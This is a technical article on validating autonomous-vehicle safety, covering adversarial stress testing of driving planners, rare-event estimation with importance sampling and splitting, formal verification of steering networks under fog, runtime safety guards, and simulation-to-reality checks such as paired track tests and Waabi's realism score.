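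The ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, used a model in which another driver unexpectedly speeds up moderately with probability 0.01 per time step and sharply with probability 0.001. The chance of no disturbance is 0.976. Suppose that either one sharp acceleration or two moderate ones would cause a crash within 20 steps. The total rewards are

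ln 0.001 + 19 × ln 0.976 = −7.4 and 2 × ln 0.01 + 18 × ln 0.976 = −9.6,

so the crash with one sharp acceleration is about ten times as likely. But the probabilities were the researchers' own choices, made in the absence of real driving data. If moderate changes of speed had a probability of 0.04 each, the crash with two of them would be the more likely one.

Most early demonstrations of AST used simple driving models. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried it on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The team also tested diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which starts with random error sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generative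 model to produce similar ones and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods found collisions that 2,000 random runs had missed. The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned to cause crashes, not the truck's failure rate. AST's collisions also relied on much less likely errors, since every drop of 2.3 in the log-probability makes a sequence ten times less likely. This is probably because the adversary lost at least 5,000 points for a run without a collision, so even extremely improbable errors were worth using to avoid that penalty.

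AST also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) describe this as a general weakness of learned search. They propose reducing the reward along a path to failure once the adversary has learned it, but they tested this only in a small grid world. DiFS's nine varied collisions may be more useful than AST's 284 similar ones to developers who want a list of things to fix.

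### Estimating how often the system fails

The direct way to estimate a failure rate P is to simulate N random situations and count the failures. The standard error of the result, as a fraction of P, is √((1 − P)/(N·P)). For a relative error ε, the evaluator needs

N ≈ (1 − P)/(P·ε²).

If P is one in a million and ε is 10%, N is 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. At ten seconds per run, one computer would take 32 years and a thousand would take 12 days. This is practical for one release in one type of scenario, but hardly for every update in hundreds of scenario types.

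Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for it. The evaluator draws situations from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and gives each failure the weight p/q:

estimated P = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the failures.

Suppose the car merges too late at one lane closure in a million, always in low light with a short gap. The evaluator chooses q so that half of the runs end in this failure, and each failure has a weight of 10^−6/0.5, or 2 × 10^−6. About 500 of 1,000 runs fail, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10^−6/1,000 = 10^−6. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain simulation would need a billion runs to reach the same precision.

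Now suppose that the car also ignores flat cones, which causes another four failures per million closures and raises the true failure rate to 5 × 10^−6. The search never found this problem, so it produced a q under which flat cones cause a failure only once in a million runs. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes such a failure. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, with a standard error of 3%.

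The method is still correct on average, but only because rare, enormous overestimates offset the usual underestimates. If a flat-cone failure turns up, it has a weight of 4, and the estimate jumps to 0.4%, about 800 times the true rate. The true standard error is about 25 times the failure rate. The evaluator can't see this in the results, because they calculate the standard error from the same runs that missed the failure.

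*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. Adaptive methods easily miss one of them and give a biased estimate. Corso and colleagues suggest treating large weights as a warning sign, but in the flat-cone example all 500 observed weights are small and equal.

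A better check is to calculate the largest weight that could occur anywhere, since the evaluator knows both p and q. Here it is at least 4. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops guarantees for a finite number of samples from inequalities of this kind. With the simplest of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a maximum weight of 4 gives 1,000 runs a 95% margin of

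4 × √(ln(40)/2,000) = 0.17.

So the evaluator can guarantee only that the failure rate is below about 17%. That bound is useless as a safety claim, but it more accurately describes what 1,000 runs from this q can rule out.

### Two faster estimates

Another approach, multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. An evaluator might start with runs in which the time to collision drops below 3 seconds, then find the share of these that drop below 2 seconds, and so on. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, the algorithm discards the safest runs, copies the more dangerous ones and varies the copies slightly. In the ideal case, where the copies behave like independent samples, an estimate with 10% relative error takes about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total.

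Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to find failures and then trained a generative model on them to serve as q. They tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, in a simulator with five other vehicles and varying weather. Runs lasted up to ten seconds and counted as failures if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

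They estimated one failure per 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles. For dangerous events, plain simulation needed about a hundred times as many runs to match the precision of their method. Splitting alone gave at most a tenfold improvement, and it was worse than plain simulation for events more common than one in a thousand. The reference value came from about 160,000 plain runs. At the estimated rate, those runs would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value was uncertain by about half in either direction.

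The individual failures were more informative than the failure rate. In some, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly reported high uncertainty about where the car ahead was. The planner did not allow for this uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Testing the two modules separately would not have revealed the problem. However, the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, so a real car might have avoided some of these crashes.

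*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported much larger gains. The vehicles around the one being tested drive naturally most of the time, but at critical moments one of them makes an adversarial move with a learned probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this task because nothing dangerous was happening in over 99% of the time steps. Feng and colleagues removed those steps and trained on the rest.

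To estimate the crash rate on a simulated two-lane highway to within 30%, plain simulation needed 190 million tests and their method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks. Their method needed 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million each for the plain method.

The evidence that the crash-rate estimates are correct is stronger for the simulation than for the tracks. In simulation, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests, with about 37 crashes, and the crash rates agreed. Running 20 million plain tests on the tracks was infeasible, so they calculated that number from the formula. One variant of their method shows the danger of under-coverage. It collected its training data with the policy it was learning, caused more and more crashes as training went on, and ended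 up underestimating the crash rate. Their tests also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so they could not find faults triggered by weather or flat cones.

### Attacking end-to-end planners

Searching is harder if the system takes camera images as input, because every test requires realistic video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) calculated that rendering a 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and that a single attack needs about 60 such clips. They avoided most of this rendering by copying the part of the network that plans the car's path and feeding it a simple overhead description of the traffic. They could then calculate directly how to change another vehicle's movements to make a collision more likely. The search took about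 30 processor-hours for each planner, and they rendered video only for the 50 scenes they kept.

Training on those scenes reduced the collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, from 28.0% to 12.2% on a separate closed-loop benchmark of dangerous scenarios, and that of another, DiffusionDrive, from 37.5% to 19.2%. But training DiffusionDrive on the scenes in which SparseDrive had failed reduced its collision rate by only 6.7 percentage points, instead of 18.3. Different planners evidently have different weaknesses, so passing a fixed set of scenes in which another system failed is weak evidence of safety. The same may be true of scenes in which an earlier release failed, so evaluators should repeat the search after each update.

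Bypassing the cameras assumes that the car detects the traffic correctly. This was reasonable for these planners, since DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. But such a search cannot reveal that a network fails to recognise flat cones.

Other generators don't need access to the planner's internals. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) steers one simulated vehicle with a generative model trained on driving data, and the planner under test reacts to it in closed loop.

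A search method's success against research planners is weak evidence of how well it would work on a mature system. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) found in *DriveSafer* that DiffusionDrive scored zero on 653 of 12,146 ordinary benchmark cases because of errors such as collisions or leaving the road. Even random testing finds plenty of failures in a planner that fails more than 5% of the time. Warner and colleagues' truck planner was a much harder target, with no collisions in 2,000 random runs.

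### Whether a failure is plausible and avoidable

Even if the simulator is accurate, a search may find events that would never happen or that no driver could survive. Beard and Baheri search partly in simplified simulators that need less computation, then replay the failures in their most accurate simulator and discard any that prove impossible there. Warner and colleagues used a specification to limit their sensor errors, allowing larger position errors at greater distances. A collision within those limits shows that the specification is too loose for this planner, even if the truck's real sensors are much better.

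To judge whether the truck could have avoided a collision, Warner and colleagues calculated the deceleration it would have needed, which is v²/(2g) for a closing speed v and a gap g. At 15 metres per second, the truck has to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared if the gap is 20 metres. If the gap is 15 metres, it has to brake at 7.5, which exceeds its limit of 7. They classed four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than this limit, and the other five as planner failures.

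This test is probably too lenient, because an avoidable collision counts as unavoidable if the planner waits too long to react. The required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, whereas the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds more than two seconds before impact.

Seyam and colleagues start the test earlier. They keep the attacking vehicle's path fixed and look for a path for the planner's vehicle that would have missed it by at least 4 metres, allowing one second to react. They rejected the 15% of attacks for which they found no such path. Their solver is given the attacker's path in advance, though, so some of the remaining scenes may still be unfair tests of the planner.

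If a worker steps out 10 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the car would have to brake at 11 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is beyond most cars. If it had slowed to 8 metres per second when it saw the cones, it would need only 3.2. Whether the failure was avoidable therefore depends on whether the evaluator expects the car to slow down near roadworks.

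Removing unavoidable collisions makes sense when choosing training scenes, but an estimate of the crash rate has to include them, just as Waymo's record has to include fatal crashes that other drivers caused.

Evaluators should also remove duplicates before reporting how many failures they found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of published scenarios in which only four were distinct, and another 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

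### When the search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because it is weak. Warner and colleagues tried different settings for AST on the same truck and scenario. It caused collisions in 96% of 300 runs at the default learning rate, but in only 3% at a sixth of that rate. With slightly worse settings, it might have found none, and the truck would have looked safer.

The 3/n rule applies to plain random runs but not to such a search, whose runs aren't random samples of real driving. Warner and colleagues' 2,000 random runs without a failure limit the failure rate to about 0.15% under their model of sensor errors. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially the same calculation to claim that a system is "almost safe" over a stated set of starting conditions. If starting points are random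 and no run fails, 2,995 runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the set is unsafe. The choice of formula matters a great deal for rare failures. To support a failure rate below one in a million, the 3/n rule needs 3 million runs without a failure, while a version in Corso and colleagues' survey, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs 1.8 trillion.

A report on a guided search should first describe the space searched: every parameter, its range and what the simulator could not vary. If the cones in the simulator can't fall over, no number of runs will find the flat-cone fault. The report should also give the number of runs, the number of independent restarts and the lowest robustness reached. A search that stopped with ρ at 0.05 metres and still falling is much less reassuring than one where ρ levelled off at 3 metres. Corso and colleagues also describe measuring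 the largest gap between tests, which would show whether most of the runs were in one corner of the space.

The most direct way to measure how well the search finds faults is to plant some, as Hawkins and Alexander did when they compared situation coverage with random testing. An evaluator could modify copies of the system so that one ignores cones in low light and another misjudges short gaps, then run the same search on each copy with the same budget. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

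Suppose the evaluator thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance that the real system has a fault of this kind. After a clean search with a 90% detection rate, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

With a detection rate of 30%, it falls only to 41%. The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble the real ones, and people tend to plant faults they have already thought of. Someone who had never considered flat cones would be unlikely to plant a fault involving them, and the search could find all 20 planted faults without ever simulating a flat cone.

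## Proving limits on output over whole sets of inputs

A search leaves gaps between the inputs it has tried, however many simulations it runs. Formal verification can cover those gaps within a defined set of inputs, such as every blend of a clear image and a foggy one. The evaluator calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the set. If every output within those bounds is safe, the network responds safely to the whole set, including inputs nobody has tested.

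### Bounds through a single unit

The usual method, bound propagation, uses the network's weights to pass a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which are easy to do with ranges. The difficulty comes from units such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

Take a toy steering network with one ReLU, whose only input is the strength of the fog, s, between 0 and 1:

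z = 3s − 1, r = max(0, z), steering = r − 2s.

Steering is in degrees, and negative values mean right. As the fog thickens, z goes from −1 to 2, r goes from 0 to 2 and −2s goes from 0 to −2. Adding the ranges of r and −2s as if they were unrelated puts the steering between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct but far too wide, because r reaches 2 only in full fog, when −2s cancels it.

Linear bounds keep track of this relationship. For z between −1 and 2, the ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so r ≤ 2(z + 1)/3 = 2s. It also never falls below z, so r ≥ 3s − 1. Substituting these into the steering formula gives

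s − 1 ≤ steering ≤ 0,

so the steering is between −1 and 0. The true range is −0.67 to 0.

If the safe limit is 0.8 degrees either way, this bound fails to prove that the network is safe, although it is. Cutting the fog range into thirds fixes this because z doesn't change sign within any third, so the ReLU is linear there and the bounds are exact.

Any error in the calculated output range makes it too wide, never too narrow. If this overestimated range satisfies a requirement, the real network must satisfy it as well, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. But the network may satisfy a requirement even when the overestimated range does not, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network has a fault. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes how loose bounds cause frequent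 false alarms.

Exact limits on a network's output are slow to compute. Each ReLU whose input range includes zero may be on or off, so k of them can have up to 2^k combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. For large networks, verifiers usually compute bounds that may be wider than the exact limits.

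Tests on a grid of inputs can establish what happens across a continuous range only if the evaluator knows how fast the outcome can change between tests. Bound propagation computes a limit on the output directly from a neural network's weights for each small piece of the range.

### Fog between the test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied the method to camera-based steering in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter bends. The car drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering, using one front camera. For each road they trained one network in clear conditions and another in a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. Because bounding larger networks takes more computation, they kept the networks small, with between 5,152 and 101,888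 ReLUs.

At each of a series of points along the road, they rendered a clear image and a fully disturbed image from exactly the same camera position. They then blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

This replaces thousands of separately varying pixels with a single number, s. They divided the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated, for each piece, how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image. The arterial road had 133 points, so each network and condition needed 2,128 calculations, which took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

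The limit on steering error comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on either side. If a car with speed v and wheelbase L has a constant steering error Δδ (in radians), then after T seconds it has moved sideways by about

v²T²Δδ/(2L).

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the car's 0.668-metre margin. T is how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway laps and reused that value for the arterial road.

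A brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car, so they applied this tolerance to the average error along the route. They call a network "certified" for a condition if the average stays within the tolerance whatever the strength of the disturbance at each point. The term does not refer to regulatory approval. Ten strengths at each of 133 points would make 10^133 combinations, too many to test by driving. The calculation covers them all because the worst average is the average of the worst errors at the individual points.

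They also had every network drive the car in the simulator with each condition at full strength. Each distance is the furthest the car strayed from the centre of the lane.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 1.32 feet, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | 0.37 feet, certified | 0.85 feet, certified | 0.54 feet, certified |
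| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | 1.95 feet, not certified | 1.00 feet, not certified | 2.19 feet, certified |

On the highway, the calculation agreed with the driving in all six cases, partly because T was fitted there, although the results stay the same over a fairly wide range of T. The arterial road is a fairer test. In the only certified case there, the network strayed the full 2.19 feet allowed, while at night the same network strayed just 1.00 feet but was not certified. This can happen because the certificate limits only how much the disturbance changes the steering. The network's errors in clear weather, when it strayed up to 1.30 feet, add to that change.

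The arterial network trained only in clear weather had a larger average steering error at an intermediate strength of both fog and low sun than at full strength. In fog, the error was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. An evaluator who calculated the average error only at full strength would have passed the network in both conditions.

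Ghalan and colleagues say these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane, but this is doubtful because it left the lane at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance. More probably, brief errors were large enough to matter but did not push the average past the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving tests at the intermediate strengths to future work, so the failures at 0.41 and 0.60 are still predictions.

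The mixed-trained network drove the arterial road cleanly in fog and at night, and no constant strength of either raised its average error above the tolerance. But strengths that changed from point to point could raise the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths that do this, so the excess is not a result of loose bounds. Real fog is patchy too, but to cause this much error it would have to vary in just the way that pushes the steering in the same direction at every point.

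These arterial results also depend on T. If T were 1.5 seconds, roughly the human reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite, the tolerance would be 52% larger. The worst averages for the mixed-trained network and the error at a fog strength of 0.41 would then be within it. Of the four, only the low-sun error would still be too large.

### What the certificates leave out

A half-and-half blend of a clear image and a foggy one differs from a picture of fog at half the density. If full fog reduces the contrast of a distant cone to 1% of its clear value, fog at half the density would reduce it to 10%, because contrast falls exponentially with density. The blend reduces it only to about 50%. A blend with 91% of the foggy image (s = 0.91) would match the distant cone, but it would make nearby objects much too faint.

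Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical model of fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images quite well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the modeled fog than to the simulator's. So even a realistic-looking set of images can be the wrong set to verify.

Averaging along the route is another weakness. If the steering error were ten times the tolerance at ten of the 133 points and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.75 of the tolerance and the network would be certified. By the formula above, the car would leave its lane within 0.6 seconds of such an error starting. Ghalan and colleagues averaged because a limit on the single worst image rejected networks that drove well. A limit on the average over each stretch of a few seconds might be a better compromise.

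The points are also about 14 metres apart, and the calculation doesn't cover camera positions between them or follow the car as it drifts and its view changes. The evidence comes from one simulator, CARLA, and the method can't yet handle rain there because the rain has a random element that changes over time.

Blending images doesn't work for knocked-over cones either. An image halfway between an upright cone and a flat one shows two transparent cones rather than one tilted cone. To cover every angle of fall, the evaluator would need a model that draws the cone at each angle and is simple enough for the verifier to analyse.

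### Larger networks and closed loops

Verification tools can handle much larger networks if the set of inputs is small enough. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, either by proving the requirement or by finding an input that broke it. The tool combines bound propagation with splitting, as in the toy example. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. Another group of problems covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

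Driving systems increasingly use transformers, whose outputs are hard to bound tightly because their attention layers multiply varying quantities together. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still at a very early stage. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and took images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ghalan and colleagues' highway networks took images of 84 by 28 pixels, while Waymo's 17-megapixel sensor captures about 7,000 times as many pixels.

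The verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

A proof that limits steering on individual images also doesn't establish that the car will stay safe over several seconds. To prove that, the verifier has to use the range of possible positions after one step as the input to the next, and the overestimates in these ranges accumulate. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a simulated car braking for a stationary obstacle. They replaced the camera with a small generative model that draws a 32-by-32-pixel image for each distance, and divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

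In the greyscale version, they proved that the car always stops in time from 6,536 cells and found crashes in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of these crashes were unavoidable, because from nearly a third of the starting conditions the car could not stop in time even with full braking. In a colour version, they have so far either proved that the car stops in time or found a crash for 82% of the cells.

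This is impressive progress, since earlier work had left 38% of the greyscale cells undecided. But the proof covers only images the generative model can produce, and Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee that a real camera would produce similar ones.

### Checking each trajectory during the drive

Developers can also leave the network unverified and check each of its outputs against a rule as the car drives. A rule such as "never go too fast to stop before an obstacle" is simple enough to analyse completely, and it applies even to camera images that nobody anticipated.

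Waymo's onboard validation layer compares each proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo describes it as an independent "hard backstop" for when a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. However, the layer uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning, so it is harder for an outsider to verify than a short list of rules. Waymo says the explicit objects from its foundation model help with validation. If the layer relies on those objects, it could miss a cone that the driving model also misses. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many crashes it prevents.

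Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, measured the effect of a simpler guard in CARLA. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits the throttle, brake or steering, and the guard changes the network's command as little as possible to satisfy them all. For a stationary obstacle, the distance the car needs is

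v²/(2a) + vδ,

where a is the braking rate and δ the delay before the brakes act. At 20 metres per second, with a = 6 metres per second squared and δ = 0.2 seconds, that is 37 metres. If the network wants to accelerate towards a barrier 30 metres away, the guard brakes instead.

The guard was added to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving network, without retraining the network. The test routes came in pairs, one with familiar objects and one with the same hazard in an unfamiliar form.

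| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with fixed surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Success rose by 10.6 percentage points, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also express as a relative improvement of 15%. They took the figures without the guard from a public leaderboard rather than from their own runs, so differences in set-up could explain some of the change. If the drop in vehicle collisions comes from the 300 runs on unfamiliar routes, it would mean 10 collisions instead of 14, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra delay is a drawback, and on a freeway a car that brakes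 unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

### What the check still has to cover

A guard can act only on hazards that the car's perception detects. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this limit by running a similar monitor on three driving networks, first with camera-based perception and then with perfect information from the simulator. On one benchmark, the monitor reduced stop-sign and red-light violations by 51% with cameras and 100% with perfect information, and collisions by 51% and 57% respectively. Better perception would therefore have prevented the remaining stop-sign and red-light violations, but most of the remaining collisions had other causes, such as wrong predictions of other vehicles' movements or failed evasive manoeuvres.

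With camera-based perception, the monitor took over before 94% of violations, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. It checked only for collisions, stop violations and getting stuck. Wang and colleagues list sensor faults and control delays among the hazards it doesn't address.

A missing rule can matter even when perception works perfectly. Suppose the car drives between two widely spaced cones into the closed freeway lane. The lane ahead is empty, the car is within the speed limit, and there are no red lights or pedestrians. The car satisfies all five of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' rules until it gets close to a worker or a parked truck. A rule against entering closed lanes would help, but only if the car detects the closure, and flat cones make that harder.

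The evaluator therefore still has to show that the rules cover the hazards in the operational design domain and that perception detects those hazards in the conditions the car will meet. This is easier than covering everything the driving network might do, because the evaluator can test each rule and each detector separately. The evaluator also needs to test the guard's response, since stopping is much safer in a car park than in a freeway lane.

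The guard's detection rate has to be measured on the driving network's own failures. If the network mishandles one lane closure in 100 and the guard independently catches 95% of such mistakes, the car still mishandles one closure in 2,000. But if the network fails because the car's perception doesn't register flat cones, a guard that uses the same perception will catch none of those mistakes, even if it detects 95% of hazards overall.

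## Checking that simulated results hold in the real world

Most of the searches, proofs and guards described so far ran in simulators, so their results apply to a real car only if it would behave the same way on a real road. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the matching real situation. An evaluator who relies on simulated tests has to measure this gap, especially in the situations where the car fails.

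### Where the differences come from

Simulated sensor data may differ from real data in ways that affect the policy. A simulator might draw cones that are too clean, or produce too few points for the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The car then detects different objects in the simulated and real versions of the same scene. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the perception module's output frame by frame. A pure end-to-end policy has no such output, so the evaluator can compare only the steering and braking. Images that look right to a person can still be wrong for the network, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their physical model of fog.

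If the simulator's physics is wrong, the same commands move the simulated vehicle differently from the real one. A simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 29 metres, but the real car needs 33 metres if its tyres allow only 6. Replaying the steering and brake commands from a real drive in the simulator isolates this kind of error. Delays in the onboard computer also change how a vehicle moves. For robots that handle objects, contact is often the hard part to simulate. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) mentions uncertain weight and friction, and cables and packaging that deform in ways simple models can't fully capture.

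Other people are harder to model than tyres. A simulated driver may leave a gap when the car signals before the cones, where a real driver would close it. This error appears only in a closed-loop simulation, where other drivers react to the car, and not in a replayed recording. Typically, the real and simulated runs match for a few seconds, then diverge once another driver has to respond to the car.

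Even a simulator that reproduces every event perfectly gives the wrong failure rate if the events occur in the wrong proportions. Suppose the car mishandles one closure in 10,000 when the cones are upright and one in 100 when some are flat. If the simulator includes flat cones in one closure per 1,000, the overall failure rate is 1.1 per 10,000 closures. If the true share is one in 50, the rate is 3.0 per 10,000. Comparing individual real runs with their simulated versions can't reveal this error, because both start from the same situation. The evaluator has to compare how often each situation occurs in the simulator and in driving logs.

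### Running the same scenario on a track

For the other three errors, the most direct check is a paired test, in which the same software drives the same scenario in simulation and in reality. The evaluator can compare outcomes (whether the car broke a safety requirement), trajectories (how far apart the two paths were) or rankings (whether the simulator ranks several policies correctly). A correct ranking is enough to choose between two software releases, but not to show that the better one is safe.

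Comparing overall statistics is easier but can mislead. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of a car that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road. It brakes in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, and on the road because it falsely detects shredded tyres. The statistics match even though the simulator has reproduced none of the real errors.

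In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) described an early paired experiment with a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped out, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The team then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

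Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were also safe on the track. The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide (24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%, respectively), and they may be too narrow because they treat repeated runs of the same case as independent.

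The 93.3% is the more worrying result. About 98% of the simulated cases were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, they would account for about five in six of all unsafe track runs, and a search in the simulator would miss every one of them. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 runs used cases that Fremont and colleagues had chosen for being close to unsafe ones. The other five runs used clearly safe cases and were all safe on the track, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

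Only one case gave a surprising result. In simulation, the car stayed 5.9 metres from the pedestrian, but in three runs on the track the distances were 1.9, 6.4 and 5.7 metres. The simulator was about right for two of the three runs, so comparing it with a single run would have made it look either better or worse than it was. Some of the variation came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

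To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings recorded on the track. Where they differed most, the real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 units apart, where a unit is a metre of distance or a second of delay. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by only 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

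Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Waabi's realism score

Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, gets its pairs from ordinary driving instead. It recreates a moment from a real drive in its simulator, Waabi World, lets the same software drive on from there, and compares the two paths. Urtasun, the company's chief executive, announced in March 2025 that the simulator had a realism score of 99.7%, and the company was still citing the figure in 2026. The formula is

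realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains this as an error of at most 10 centimetres for every 30 metres the truck travels. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, or 600 metres at highway speed, so if the error keeps growing at that rate, it reaches 2 metres by the end. The published formula doesn't distinguish between errors along the road and errors sideways. An error of 2 metres along the road is less than a tenth of a second of driving and would rarely matter, but the same error sideways would put part of the truck in the next lane.

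The average can also be high when the simulation misses rare failures. Suppose Waabi compares 1,000 short drives. The score is 99.9% in 998 of them and zero in the other two, where the real truck behaves very differently from the simulated one. The average is still 99.7%, though those two drives might be the only ones in which the real truck failed to recognise an obstacle.

Waabi's five published examples are all routine lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. The company has run many thousands of comparisons, including hard braking and oncoming traffic. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at its competitor Wayve, told Transport Topics that the match was "a strong result" but that its significance was unclear without technical details. His assessment seems fair. The score is good evidence that the simulator reproduces everyday highway driving. Urtasun calls it "irrefutable evidence"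 of realism, but supporting that claim would require at least the lowest scores and a separate figure for drives in which the truck made a mistake.

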